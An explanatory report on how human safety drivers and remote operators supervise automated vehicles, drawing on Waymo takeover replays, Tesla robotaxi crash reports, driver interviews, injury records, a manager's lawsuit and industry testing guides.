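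Researchers can avoid predicting people's reactions by keeping the replay very short. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) considers roughly the first second after a car's action changes and assumes that others behave as they did before, since they have had little time to respond. A second is too short for many of the failures a safety driver has to catch. The Alcalá car, for example, would still have been almost 32 metres from the crosswalk one second after failing to brake at the 40-metre mark.

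### What Waymo's drivers prevented

Waymo's data cover 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in 2019, and 65,000 driverless miles between January 2019 and September 2020. The cars had 20 actual contacts, including very minor ones, and the replays added 27 that drivers had apparently prevented. In two of the 20, the replay showed that the impact would have been worse without the takeover, so Schwall and colleagues list those two under their simulated outcomes:

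| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, mostly with crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist running into a stopped Waymo | 1 | 2 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Safety drivers seem to have been most useful where vehicles crossed paths. In four cases, another car tried to pass on the right as the Waymo was about to turn right. The safety driver took over each time, whereas in the replay the software turned and the cars collided. Drivers could do little about rear-end collisions, because a car stopped at a red light usually has nowhere to go when another vehicle is about to hit it.

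One of the 20 contacts happened without a safety driver, so the supervised cars had 19. They would have had 46 without takeovers. On these figures, the drivers reduced the contact rate by 59%, from one every 133,000 miles to one every 321,000. Five of the eight contacts serious enough to set off an airbag were simulated.

This is unusually direct evidence that supervision helped, but it does not mean that the drivers caught 59% of the car's errors. Nearly all the contacts involved a mistake by somebody else, and the count leaves out errors that the driver missed but that hurt nobody. The result also depends on Waymo's own model of human behaviour and on case-by-case judgements. In the head-on case, the analysts assumed that a motorist driving the wrong way was too impaired or tired to react, so in the replay the motorist's car hit the stationary Waymo at 29 mph.

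None of the actual or simulated contacts was likely to cause severe injuries. By the rule of three, having no such contacts in 6.1 million miles is consistent with a rate as high as one every 2 million miles. Schwall and colleagues accept that 6.1 million miles is too few to draw conclusions about severe crashes.

### Takeovers that cause crashes

A takeover can also cause a crash, as in Marunouchi, where the operator's weak braking overrode the shuttle's stronger braking. The clearest recent cases come from Tesla, whose staff sometimes drive its robotaxis remotely.

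Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* describes two crashes in Austin, Texas, that happened while a remote operator was driving. In July 2025, a car would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for help. The remote operator took over and drove it up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury. In January 2026, another monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. In May 2026, a remote operator in Houston trying to get a car out of a dead-end street hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026).

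*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts five such crashes up to September 2026. In at least four, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself, so the operator was not taking over to prevent a collision. The operator had time to think but had to judge the car's surroundings from a distance.

Both Electrek and Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, remark that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. This is because companies file these reports only after a crash. Tesla does not disclose how often its remote operators take over, so the five crashes involving takeovers could mean that one takeover in ten ends in a crash, or one in 10,000.

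Waymo avoids this risk by having its remote staff advise the software, which can reject their suggestions. The company told a US senator in February 2026 that specially trained staff could also prompt a stuck car to move at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, but had done so only in training.

A safety driver can interfere without meaning to. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a January 2026 crash in Atlanta, where the safety driver of a May Mobility car fell asleep with one hand on the steering wheel. The hand prevented the car from steering, and the car hit a fire hydrant. The software might have made the turn if nobody had been in that seat.

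### Tesla's monitored robotaxis

Tesla began its Austin service in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a safety monitor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). TechSpot reports that the monitor sat in the front passenger seat. Moving the monitor out of the driver's seat brought the cars under the federal reporting rules for automated driving, according to ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble*. But Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the monitor was behind the wheel in the crashes involving a fence and a barricade.

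A monitor in the passenger seat of a standard Model Y has no pedals and can only reach across to the steering wheel. Tesla's crash narratives, as Electrek reports them, do not specify what controls the monitors had. They mention monitors asking for remote help, but never mention them braking, steering or pressing a stop button.

Under a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), companies must report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. Tesla was the only operator of such vehicles to redact every crash narrative, arguing that competitors could use the information to judge its progress and that disclosure would harm it financially. In May 2026 it released all 17 narratives for crashes between July 2025 and March 2026, each of which happened with a monitor on board. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson,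 2026) reports that federal records on crashes in customers' Teslas, which use driver-assistance software, still contained redactions in November 2026.

In eight of the 17 robotaxi crashes, another road user ran into the Tesla, and in six of those the Tesla was stationary. Another two were the remote-driving crashes, one involved a dog and one followed a punctured tyre. In the other five, the automated system drove into stationary objects: a metal chain, a trailer hitch, a wooden pole, a kerb and a parked tow truck.

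Those five crashes are the most useful for judging supervision, because an attentive person with a brake might have prevented them. The car hit the chain at 6 mph, a speed from which emergency braking takes about half a metre. But the monitor would have had to notice the chain, and realise that the car had not detected it, several metres earlier. The car's left mirror hit the tow truck, and a monitor in the right-hand seat would have been poorly placed to judge that gap.

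In the latest count, Motorhead lists 43 crashes from July 2025 to the end of September 2026, 19 with monitors and 24 in driverless cars, which Tesla introduced in January 2026. Loynds also puts the total above 40, and reports eight crashes involving the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built taxi. In four of those eight, the car had a human supervisor, a steering wheel and a brake pedal, so the supervisor could do much more than someone in a passenger seat.

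Critics have used the mileage to argue that the monitored cars were dangerous. Fortune (2026) divides an estimated 800,000 miles by 14 crashes to get one crash every 57,000 miles. It compares this with Tesla's figure for the average American driver, which is one minor collision every 229,000 miles. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*, quotes Electrek calling the difference "a fundamental performance gap".

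Tesla says that customers using its supervised driving software have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, a claim that Motorhead disputes. That figure covers cars other than the robotaxis, mostly driven by their owners, and leaves out minor collisions. EVwire's defence of the robotaxis is more relevant. It points out that the average speed in the 17 crashes was 5.9 mph and that nobody suffered a major injury. Electrek, which had criticised the redactions, agreed after reading the narratives that most of the crashes were not Tesla's fault.

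The critics' rate is also uncertain. For the nine crashes up to November 2025, TechSpot uses about 500,000 miles, which gives one crash every 55,000 miles. Fortune puts the distance by then at 700,000 paid miles, which would give one every 78,000. If "paid" miles exclude driving without passengers, the total distance was greater still, and those extra miles belong in the rate because the crash count includes cars carrying only the monitor. The crash count can also change, since the narratives released in May include 15 crashes by the end of January, not 14.

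NHTSA warns that the reports may be incomplete or unverified, because companies must file them before they have checked every detail. In its report on a June 2026 crash, Tesla wrote in the narrative that the car was coming to a stop but entered in a data field that it was reversing. According to Motorhead, Tesla also recorded its automated system as engaged in all five crashes in which a remote operator was driving, and in two of them did not list a remote operator in the driver field. Anyone who sorted the records by those fields would attribute a remote operator's mistake to the software.

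### The driverless comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, tried to make a fairer comparison with human drivers. It collected crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not crashes, and judged which of the rest a motorist would normally report to the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads, it put 22% in that category.

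IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that driverless Waymos were involved in 64 of those crashes over about 50 million miles, or one every 780,000 miles. That rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower overall.

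The researchers had to judge which crashes were reportable, and other analysts might judge differently. But the comparison may understate Waymo's advantage, because motorists fail to report about half of all crashes, while companies have strong reasons to report theirs.

The same filter would greatly change the Tesla comparison. If 22% of the 14 crashes were reportable, there would be about three in 800,000 miles, or one every 260,000 miles. That is close to the human rate the IIHS figures imply, roughly one every 250,000 miles. But three crashes are too few to show whether the cars did better or worse than human drivers, and Tesla's crashes may differ from the ones IIHS examined.

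The IIHS result is strong evidence that Waymo's finished service is safer than ordinary driving in most of these cities. It does not show that Waymo could have done without safety drivers earlier. Waymo's own replays suggest that these drivers prevented 27 contacts in 2019 alone. The company added those scenes to a library for testing later versions of its software, so the safety drivers also contributed to the driverless cars' record.

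Waymo also chose when and where to remove the drivers. Its early driverless service around Phoenix ran only on roads with speed limits up to 45 mph, and not in heavy rain or dust storms. A company that removes drivers first where its cars perform best will have a good driverless record there, even if the cars still need supervision elsewhere.

A person on board could easily have resolved some driverless failures. Understanding AI describes a Waymo that ran over the foot of a teenager who had got out while it was moving, then stayed on the foot for more than eight minutes. Another Waymo stopped in a freeway lane just past an entrance ramp. More than two minutes later, a car trying to get round the Waymo hit a pickup truck, which fell onto the road below.

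### Separating the driver from the car

A supervised fleet's crash rate depends on both how often its cars make dangerous errors and how often its drivers fail to correct them, so two fleets can have the same crash rate even if one's cars make far more errors. If one fleet's cars make a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its drivers miss 1% of them, and another's make one every 50,000 miles and its drivers miss half, both fleets crash once every 100,000 miles. Without drivers, the first would crash 50 times as often as the second.

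Comparing supervised and driverless cars from one company does not isolate the effect of supervision. Motorhead puts Tesla's driverless mileage at nearly 2 million miles by September 2026, with about one crash every 80,000 miles. That is a lower crash rate than the one per 57,000 miles for monitored cars, but it does not show that the monitors made things worse. The software had changed in the meantime, the two mileage figures may not count the same driving, and as of July Tesla still used in-car supervision on faster routes.

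IIHS could not make this comparison for Waymo either. Another 25 of the company's reportable crashes happened under human supervision, but companies do not have to report their mileage or whether it involved a human driver. Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, and Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* notes that no other major robotaxi operator does. IIHS has asked NHTSA to require standardised mileage reporting. Separate totals for supervised and driverless miles, broken down by software version and type of road, would remove much of the confusion.

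Mileage alone doesn't show how often safety drivers miss errors. To measure that, companies would have to replay every takeover to identify the necessary ones, and search the logs for errors that nobody corrected, including harmless ones. If the replays showed that 380 takeovers were necessary and the logs contained another 20 errors that drivers had missed, drivers would have missed 20 of 400 errors, or 5%. To show how often remote operators crash, companies would also need to count the remote takeovers that ended safely.

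With those records, a company could test whether a second person in the car is worth the expense. It could randomly assign one or two people to cars with the same software and routes, then compare the share of the cars' errors that each group missed. If a second person halved the miss rate from 5% to 2.5%, the company would need about 900 errors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a car errs every 1,000 miles, the test would take about 1.8 million miles in total, less than a third of the distance Waymo's supervised cars drove around Phoenix in 2019.

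## What safety drivers report about the work

A company's logs record when a safety driver took control, but not what the driver expected the car to do or why they waited. Chu and colleagues interviewed 26 safety drivers remotely, for about an hour each, between March and July 2022. All had worked in China, and they averaged 6.8 years of professional driving experience, often in taxis or for ride-hailing platforms. Nine had left their jobs, which may have made them freer to criticise.

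The researchers recruited safety drivers through professional groups, social media and personal contacts, and deliberately included drivers from different companies. A sample like this can show the range of problems drivers face, but its percentages may not hold for all safety drivers.

### Learning to predict the car

The companies trained new drivers for weeks or months, first on closed courses and then in traffic. One driver said about half of their group failed the exams. Many drivers still found the theory hard to apply on the road. One had learned in training that the radar often missed low objects, but remembered to act on this only after a scare with an obstacle. Another needed about a year to get to know the car.

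A driver who knows how the car tends to behave can prepare to take over before it makes a mistake. If the car has often braked late at one crosswalk, the driver can move a foot over the brake on the approach, look for pedestrians and decide at what point to step in. In the earlier calculation for a 40-metre braking point, an unprepared driver took about two of the 4.2 available seconds to notice that the car had not slowed. A prepared driver can avoid most of that delay, or take over before the 40-metre mark and not need to react at all.

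Reaction-time studies largely fail to measure this skill, because their participants have had little time to learn how the system usually behaves and because a driver who brakes before anything goes wrong has no reaction time to record. The published averages may therefore understate what an experienced driver can do on a familiar street. They are more relevant to failures the driver has never seen. One of the Chinese drivers said that some situations left too little time for anyone to change the outcome.

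A software update can make a driver's knowledge of the car outdated. Drivers told Chu and colleagues that engineers gave them only a rough idea of what had changed and did not know when the car might fail. One described a new version with many strange problems that the engineers could not explain. Another took out a car that an engineer had said was fixed and almost hit an obstacle.

If an update removes a fault, a driver who still takes over at the old trouble spot does little harm, though the engineers will not find out whether their fix works. A new fault in a place where the car used to drive well is much more dangerous, because the driver has learned to relax there. Suppose a driver misses one failure in 100 at places they distrust and one in four at places they trust. If the car makes 100 dangerous errors, all in distrusted places, the driver misses about one. If an update then halves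 the number of errors to 50, but ten of these occur in trusted places, the driver misses about three, and the test has become more dangerous.

After a software update, drivers can relearn how the car behaves only by watching it in traffic. A driver who needs a year to know a car will never fully know one whose software changes every month, although some of its behavior will carry over between versions. Drivers said their companies paid less attention to how well they understood the car once they were no longer novices.

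### Pressure to wait

Some companies asked drivers to wait longer before intervening. One driver explained that if they took over as soon as something felt wrong, the engineers would never learn what the car would have done. Another company asked its drivers to intervene sooner, and they rarely let the car approach its limits. One driver admitted to occasionally leaving a car alone out of curiosity when it behaved strangely on an empty road.

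Most drivers followed their company's guidance in routine situations but said they would ignore it in an emergency. Twenty-one of the 26 preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the software might be right. This is only partly reassuring, because a driver who has agreed to hold back will let a situation develop further before it feels like an emergency. By then the driver may have too little time to stop, like many of the participants who hit the obstacle in Victor and colleagues' experiments.

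For 23 of the drivers, the automated system shut down as soon as they intervened, so taking control on instinct would also cancel the system's response when that response was correct.

### Blame and pay

Under Chinese law at the time, the safety driver was responsible for traffic violations even when the software alone had caused them. One driver said the company paid some compensation for a citation but could not restore the points lost from a driving licence, which drivers need for almost any other job open to them. Eight said their companies would punish or even dismiss them for an accident, and two-thirds thought their company assigned responsibility unfairly.

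One driver said that a driver who takes over just before a crash may be blamed for contributing to it, while one who does nothing has failed to do the job. At another company, an experienced driver who trained a novice was held responsible for the novice's accidents.

Fear of blame gives drivers a reason to watch the road but also to keep quiet about near misses. Engineers need those reports so they can fix faults before anyone is hurt. Chu and colleagues did not measure how much drivers concealed, but some drivers held back their ideas about faults for fear of seeming incompetent. One driver had reported the same problem at an intersection several times without seeing it fixed.

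Chu and colleagues describe safety drivers as usually low-paid workers with few other ways to earn a living, but give no wage figures. One driver said the pay was not very good but covered their needs, and that insurance and a housing fund made the job better than driving for the ride-hailing company Didi. Drivers with few alternatives may find it hard to refuse a car they consider unsafe. One prayed every morning to come home safely. Another wanted the technology to improve enough to make the work easier without making the job unnecessary.

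### Whether drivers notice their attention falling

Twenty-four of the 26 safety drivers said that supervising took much more attention than driving. Few had noticed their attention fall during a long drive, and some thought it improved. One called the work "very brain-intensive" and felt very tired by the end of the day.

These accounts seem to contradict the vigilance research. Chu and colleagues point out that the drivers worked on busy city streets, faced real danger and usually drove for no more than an hour at a time. They also acknowledge that drivers may not have wanted to admit to lapses. The hour limit is probably the weakest of these explanations, since in laboratory tasks most of the decline happens in the first half hour. People are also bad at judging their own inattention, because someone who misses a hazard may never learn of it if no harm follows. The interviews are good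 evidence that supervising is tiring, but only a camera or a staged failure could show whether these drivers stayed alert.

### Supervising a bus with passengers and a timetable

Most of the Chinese drivers' work was testing, but the operators of an automated minibus in Oxfordshire also had a public service to run. For *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project* (2024), Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst interviewed all six operators towards the end of each of two services in 2023. They also interviewed the operators' trainer. The first service ran round the Milton Park business park at up to 20 mph. The second made a 10-kilometre round trip to Didcot Parkway railway station, partly on a 40 mph road. The operators had 4 to 16 years' experience as bus drivers and received less than two days of extra training.

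The operator in the driver's seat had to supervise the bus, drive it whenever the system could not, keep to the timetable and help passengers. The bus stopped behind parked vehicles instead of passing them, sometimes so close that the operator had to turn the steering wheel as far as it would go to get round. Operators also drove through roadworks by hand. A tablet showed icons for upcoming crossings and junctions, and overriding them in the wrong order could make the bus brake harshly, a fault the developer later corrected. To use the tablet, operators had to look away from the road shortly before a place where someone might step into it.

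When the bus was empty and the road quiet, the operators let it drive almost the whole route. With passengers on board, they often took control to spare them a sudden stop, and in heavy traffic they did so to avoid holding up the vehicles behind. One operator regularly took over near the entrance to an old power station because the bus tended to brake harshly there. A log of disengagements would therefore make the software look worse at rush hour, even if it was driving the same way it did at noon.

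On most trips, a second member of staff rode along to assist the operator and talk to passengers. Flower and colleagues report that during the second service, the bus company let operators choose whether to work alone, and most felt confident enough to do so. Their confidence is weak evidence that one person would notice as much as two. The bus was fullest at the start and end of the working day, when operators also had to pay the most attention to traffic.

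Experience helped these operators predict what the bus would do, but it also taught some of them to wait before intervening. At first they took control "for every small reason", often because the bus came too close to the kerb. They later learned that it usually corrected itself. One operator waited until the bus began to cross the white line. Another said the bus had gone up on the kerb at a roundabout earlier on the day of the interview. The operator had not taken over immediately because the bus often came close to the kerb without touching it. The Gunma University bus driver in Oita made the same mistake.

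Flower and colleagues state that neither service had any safety incidents or near misses, so the project presumably did not count the kerb event as either. Interviews can reveal events like this, which do no damage but show how much error an operator has come to accept.

The trainer regarded the bus as a second layer of protection because it should respond correctly if an operator lost concentration. Several operators saw themselves as the backup for the bus. Both views are reasonable, but if relying on one layer leads to lower demands on the other, the two together protect people less than they appear to.

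Unlike the Chinese driver who ended the day exhausted, the operators felt less tired than after an ordinary bus shift, and none found the work boring. They supervised in two-hour turns, having abandoned one-hour turns within four days. They worked on the bus only about two days a week, had no fares to collect and were proud to be part of something new. They also wanted to continue, which gave them a reason to be positive. Flower and colleagues had no measurements of takeover times or eye movements to compare with these accounts. The interviews show that experienced bus drivers can enjoy this work for a few weeks, but provide little evidence of how alert they would be after a year.

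### Injuries to the people supervising

The operators at Milton Park took over to protect their passengers from hard braking, which can also injure the person in the driver's seat. The news site TechCrunch obtained injury records that employers had filed with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator. The records include at least 24 injuries to people testing vehicles from Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, in 2024 and 2025, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. Most were sprains, whiplash and similar injuries from sudden braking or swerving.

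Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 of the injuries in 2025, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason. At least two other cases also had no clear cause, so the software may have reacted to an obstacle that did not exist. Zoox drivers described cars braking for imaginary debris, and some cars stopped abruptly because an internal fault had shut down the whole automated system. Drivers told TechCrunch that Zoox's test cars were still braking too hard in July 2026.

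Even a justified hard stop can injure the driver. SlashGear describes a Waymo that detected children in its path and braked so sharply that the driver missed 175 days of work. If the children were in danger, the stop that injured the driver also protected them. A car braking at 7 m/s² from 30 km/h stops in 1.2 seconds, which leaves an unprepared driver almost no time to brace. Keeping hands ready at the wheel is also risky. When another Waymo unexpectedly reversed, its fast-turning steering wheel caught the driver's hand and bent it until he heard a crack.

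False alarms may also teach drivers to override the brakes. Suppose a car brakes hard 100 times on a road that looks clear, 99 times for nothing and once because its sensors have detected a pedestrian the driver cannot see. A driver who has learned to press the accelerator every time may hit that pedestrian. The news reports on the injuries describe no such case, but the Milton Park operators were already taking over to prevent harsh braking, and an override of this kind had led to the shuttle collision in Marunouchi.

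A driver who expects phantom braking also has to watch the traffic behind, which takes attention away from the road ahead. Chinese safety drivers told Chu and colleagues that their cars drove cautiously and were prone to being rear-ended, and that novices did not always keep track of the vehicles behind them.

Waymo responded to the injury reports by saying that safety is its main priority and pointing to the tens of millions of miles its cars have driven with human operators. Zoox said that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were minimal compared with the millions of miles it had tested. But mileage is a poor measure of danger to employees, because an injury rate that is low per mile can be high per worker. Suppose, for example, that Transdev's 11 injuries happened over 10 million miles at an average of 20 mph, or about one injury every 900,000 miles. That driving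 would take 500,000 hours, or a year's work for 250 people, so about one driver in 23 would have been injured that year.

Nobody can calculate the injury rate without knowing how many hours the drivers worked. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* notes that injuries rose as the companies drove more test miles, so the cars did not necessarily become more dangerous. Some of Waymo's injuries happened in its depots, not on the street. The records cover only employees, not passengers, and omit hard stops that hurt nobody. They do show that hard braking has injured test drivers badly enough to keep some off work for months. To find out how often the braking was unnecessary, the companies would have to match each injury to the car's recording.

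### A manager's allegations against Tesla

The managers who oversee safety drivers can be overstretched too. In July 2026 Javier Medrano, who had managed Tesla's test fleet in Houston, sued the company in federal court, alleging that it fired him for raising safety concerns. His duties included auditing video, riding with drivers each week and handling incidents. He says he was the only manager for 38 safety drivers, while Tesla's baseline was one for every 15. Engadget's *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'* reports that he attributes this baseline to Tesla's Autopilot director.

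If 38 people each drove for 40 hours a week, they would produce 1,520 hours of video. A manager would need 76 hours a week to watch 5% of it, compared with 30 hours for a team of 15. Leaving video unwatched was one of Uber's failings before the Tempe crash. But the Houston fleet ran in three shifts, so an even split would put only about 13 drivers on the road at once. Whether the alleged ratio was dangerous depends partly on whether Tesla meant its baseline to apply to each shift or to the whole team, and on who was in charge while Medrano slept.

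Medrano's complaint alleges that no other manager was available when a test car was in a collision at 2:05 a.m. on 30 March 2025. He says he took the emergency call while "physically asleep" and later could not remember it. He allegedly gave the driver unsafe advice, and she stayed at the scene for an hour, where a person who seemed impaired approached her. News reports disagree about the collision. Electrek's *Tesla self-driving manager describes scary conditions in robotaxi testing* reports that the test car hit a member of the public, while Kenney (2026) writes in *New Lawsuit From Tesla Manager Calls Self-Driving EVs 'Rolling Hazards'* that another vehicle sideswiped the test car. In either case, the alleged management failure came after the impact, so the incident does not show that a lack of managers caused the crash.

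Reports also differ on who worked the longest hours. Electrek writes that the test drivers averaged 60 to 80 hours a week. Richman (2026), in *Ex-Tesla Manager Labels Self-Driving Car Tests 'Highly Dangerous' In New Lawsuit*, writes that Medrano himself worked up to 80. If Electrek is right, the allegation is far more serious for the public, because the exhausted people were responsible for stopping the cars.

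The Next Web's *Tesla whistleblower describes dangerous understaffing while testing Full Self-Driving in Houston* adds that the drivers belonged to a "Rodeo Team", which deliberately took cars into dangerous situations and intervened at the last moment to collect training data. The other news reports on the lawsuit do not mention this. If it is accurate, these drivers had even less time to spare than the Chinese drivers whose companies asked them to hold back.

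Tesla did not respond to Electrek's request for comment, and The Next Web reported that the company had made no public statement on the allegations. According to Medrano's complaint, his managers told him at the time that he should delegate better and did not seem to be "drowning". He says that after dismissing him on 1 May 2025, Tesla promoted one of his subordinates and brought in two more team leaders from Dallas. That would suggest the company came to see the job as too big for one person, although it could have had other reasons for reorganising the team.

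Medrano, who is representing himself, wants his job back and compensation, and his complaint gives only his side. But his central claims are unusually easy to check, because Tesla's staff rosters would show how many drivers he managed and how long everyone worked, and the test car's recording should show who hit whom.

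## Rules, safety cases and ethics review

If Tesla did give one manager 38 safety drivers, it exceeded its own baseline, but the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's industry guide for safety drivers sets no maximum number of drivers per manager. The guide is also voluntary. Daimler, Ford, General Motors, Toyota and Uber contributed to it and issued it in November 2019, the same month as the NTSB's report on Uber's fatal crash in Tempe.

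### What the guides ask of safety drivers

The consortium recommends that safety drivers have held a licence for at least three years, with no serious traffic offence in that time. They should also pass a driving assessment, a drug test and a criminal record check. Interviewers should look for people who are interested in new technology but not "naively confident" in it.

Training starts in a classroom and moves to a closed course, where drivers first practise stopping and swerving by hand. They then supervise the automated system in scripted scenes whose outcome the trainers know. Finally, in an exercise called fault injection, the trainers deliberately cause failures that the driver has to correct. The consortium says companies should never do this on public roads. Drivers must pass written and practical tests before they go into traffic, where an experienced colleague supervises them at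 first. For refresher training, they return to the closed course to practise skills they rarely need on the road.

During a shift, the driver may not use a phone, eat, smoke or wear headphones, and the crew should talk only about operating the vehicle safely. The consortium suggests a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving. It also wants companies to record the driver's state and warn inattentive drivers or, if there are no warnings, review the recordings periodically. Such reviews are a weak safeguard if managers rarely look at the recordings, as happened at Uber.

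Any change of crew, vehicle or trip restarts the pre-trip checks. Managers should tell the crew at least once a day what has changed in the software and what the system is known to do badly. This briefing addresses a complaint of the Chinese safety drivers, who often learned of a new fault only when the car made a mistake. It can cover only faults that the engineers have already found.

In 2020, SAE International incorporated the consortium's guide into J3018, its standard for road testing. The standard recommends pairing novices with experienced testers. Engineers may adjust the software during a drive only after a qualified person has judged the risk acceptable. They should also check that added equipment does not interfere with the vehicle's original systems. That kind of conflict led Uber to switch off the Volvo's automatic braking.

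The UK code of practice leaves more to the company. TRL's *StreetWise* (2019) reports that the code then in force called for procedures to prevent fatigue, such as a maximum length for each trial period, but let the company choose that length. PAS 1881, the British specification for trials, covers assurance that the override works, but the company still needs evidence that its driver will notice a failure and act in time.

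### Evidence and judgement

The consortium says that its recommended times draw on developers' experience and on research into human limitations. It cites very little of that research. For most of its recommendations, it offers only reasoning or the agreement of its members:

| Recommendation | Basis that the consortium gives |
|---|---|
| Three years' licence, clean record, drug test, interviews | Agreement among members |
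| Practice with staged failures | Reasoning that it prepares drivers to take control |
| 15-minute break every two hours | Judgement |
| Written limit on daily hours | Legal limits of 8 to 12 hours for pilots, air traffic controllers, commercial drivers and train crews |
| Ban on phones and headphones | Agreement among members |
| Monitoring of the driver's attention | Reasoning that attention wanders as failures become rarer |
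| Two people on board in early testing | Reasoning that the driver can then concentrate on safety |
| New briefing after any change | Agreement among members |

The consortium cites a scientific paper on fatigue by Marcora, Staiano and Manning, but its title is about how mental fatigue affects physical performance. The consortium acknowledges that no definitive research exists on shift limits for safety drivers.

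Some of these judgements rest on better evidence than the consortium reports. Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment supports the phone ban, and Uber's experience is a reason to enforce it with a camera. The evidence for monitoring is weaker, because in Victor and colleagues' study reminders kept participants watching the road but did not clearly improve their takeovers.

The break schedule has the least support, because most of the decline in attention during laboratory monitoring tasks occurred within the first half hour. A two-person crew could swap places more often than every two hours.

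Training also needs more than facts about the system, because some of Victor and colleagues' participants were given those facts and still hit the obstacle. Fault injection at least makes drivers practise responding to staged failures. The consortium does not say how many of these failures a driver should correct, or what share they may miss, before they are ready for traffic.

### A London safety case

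A company that wants to test on public roads may have to combine such measures into a safety case. TRL, the British transport research company that wrote PAS 1881, published a shortened safety case for trials by the software developer FiveAI in the London boroughs of Bromley and Croydon. FiveAI planned to carry recruited passengers in modified Ford Mondeos along a seven-mile route between the two town centres, on roads with speed limits of up to 30 mph.

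The main hazards that TRL identified were:

- harm to passengers, including while they got in and out
- incidents in automated or manual driving
- injuries to people in the car in a collision
- unsafe acts by other road users
- an impaired or distracted safety driver
- a passenger falling ill

People outside the car appear by name only as a possible source of unsafe acts, though "incidents" presumably includes hitting them.

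FiveAI reduced these risks before the safety driver had to do anything. Its engineers tested new software in simulation, then at the Millbrook test track, then on the road without passengers. TRL examined the route and its record of serious collisions. The Mondeos kept their original safety features, which the automated system did not affect. A test engineer sat beside the driver and watched the software, and staff could ground the fleet after an incident.

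FiveAI's safety case calls the safety driver "the primary mitigation" for the risks of automated driving, but a distracted driver is also one of the hazards. To reduce that hazard, FiveAI limited driving hours, trained its drivers and assessed their performance and workload. The published version of the safety case does not mention a camera to warn drivers who looked away.

TRL states that the safety case is meant to make the risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In British safety law, this means that a company must keep adding precautions until the cost, time and trouble of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. To show that its risks are ALARP, a company therefore has to consider the precautions it rejected as well as those it adopted.

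Speed is one example. Suppose the car should start braking 40 metres from a crosswalk but does not. At 30 mph, emergency braking at 7 m/s² takes 12.8 metres, which leaves the driver about 2.0 seconds to notice and act. At 20 mph, the driver would have 3.8 seconds. FiveAI may have had good reasons to drive at 30 mph, such as keeping up with traffic, but it should explain in an ALARP argument why they outweighed nearly doubling the driver's time to react.

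The published safety case contains no such comparison. It states that suitable precautions have reduced every identified risk to a tolerable level, but gives no takeover times, rate of missed failures or estimate of the remaining risk. It describes measures that should help meet Koopman and Osyk's conditions, including driver training and track tests of the software, but does not show that the car and driver met them, so Croydon residents who read it had to take it on trust that the driver could take over successfully.

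TRL says that the full safety case contains evidence for each decision about risk, and that the boroughs and the insurer received the evidence they required. Some of that evidence may have concerned takeovers. FiveAI could have collected such evidence at Millbrook by staging failures without telling drivers when to expect them.

The review is also only partly independent. TRL calls itself the independent safety assessor, but it wrote the safety case and belonged to the project consortium. Direct Line, the insurer that assessed liability, also belonged to the consortium, although an insurer has its own money at stake if a trial goes wrong.

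A second trial, on private roads open to the public at the Royal Arsenal in Greenwich, depended much less on the safety driver taking over quickly. According to TRL's *Smart Mobility Living Lab Shared Research Programme* (2019), the Nissan minibus had a route of less than a mile with a 5 mph limit. At that speed, a driver with a 1.5-second reaction time can stop in less than 4 metres. A software engineer and a steward accompanied the safety driver, and at least one marshal stood along the route. The safety case for this trial listed a collision with a pedestrian as a separate hazard.

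StreetDrone had developed its automated system on a Renault Twizy, which is much smaller than the Nissan used in the Greenwich trial. The company repeated some of its analysis and track testing with the Nissan. TRL reports that StreetDrone trained the safety drivers and certified their competence itself.

### The law in late 2026

As of April 2026, the United States had no federal rules requiring companies to manage the risks of testing automated vehicles on public roads (NTSB, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*). NHTSA can investigate vehicles and order recalls, but its safety standards mostly assume a human driver (Congressional Research Service, *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles*, 2025). In January 2025 the agency proposed a national programme for evaluating automated vehicles, but participation would have been voluntary (NHTSA, *ADS-Equipped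 Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*, 2025).

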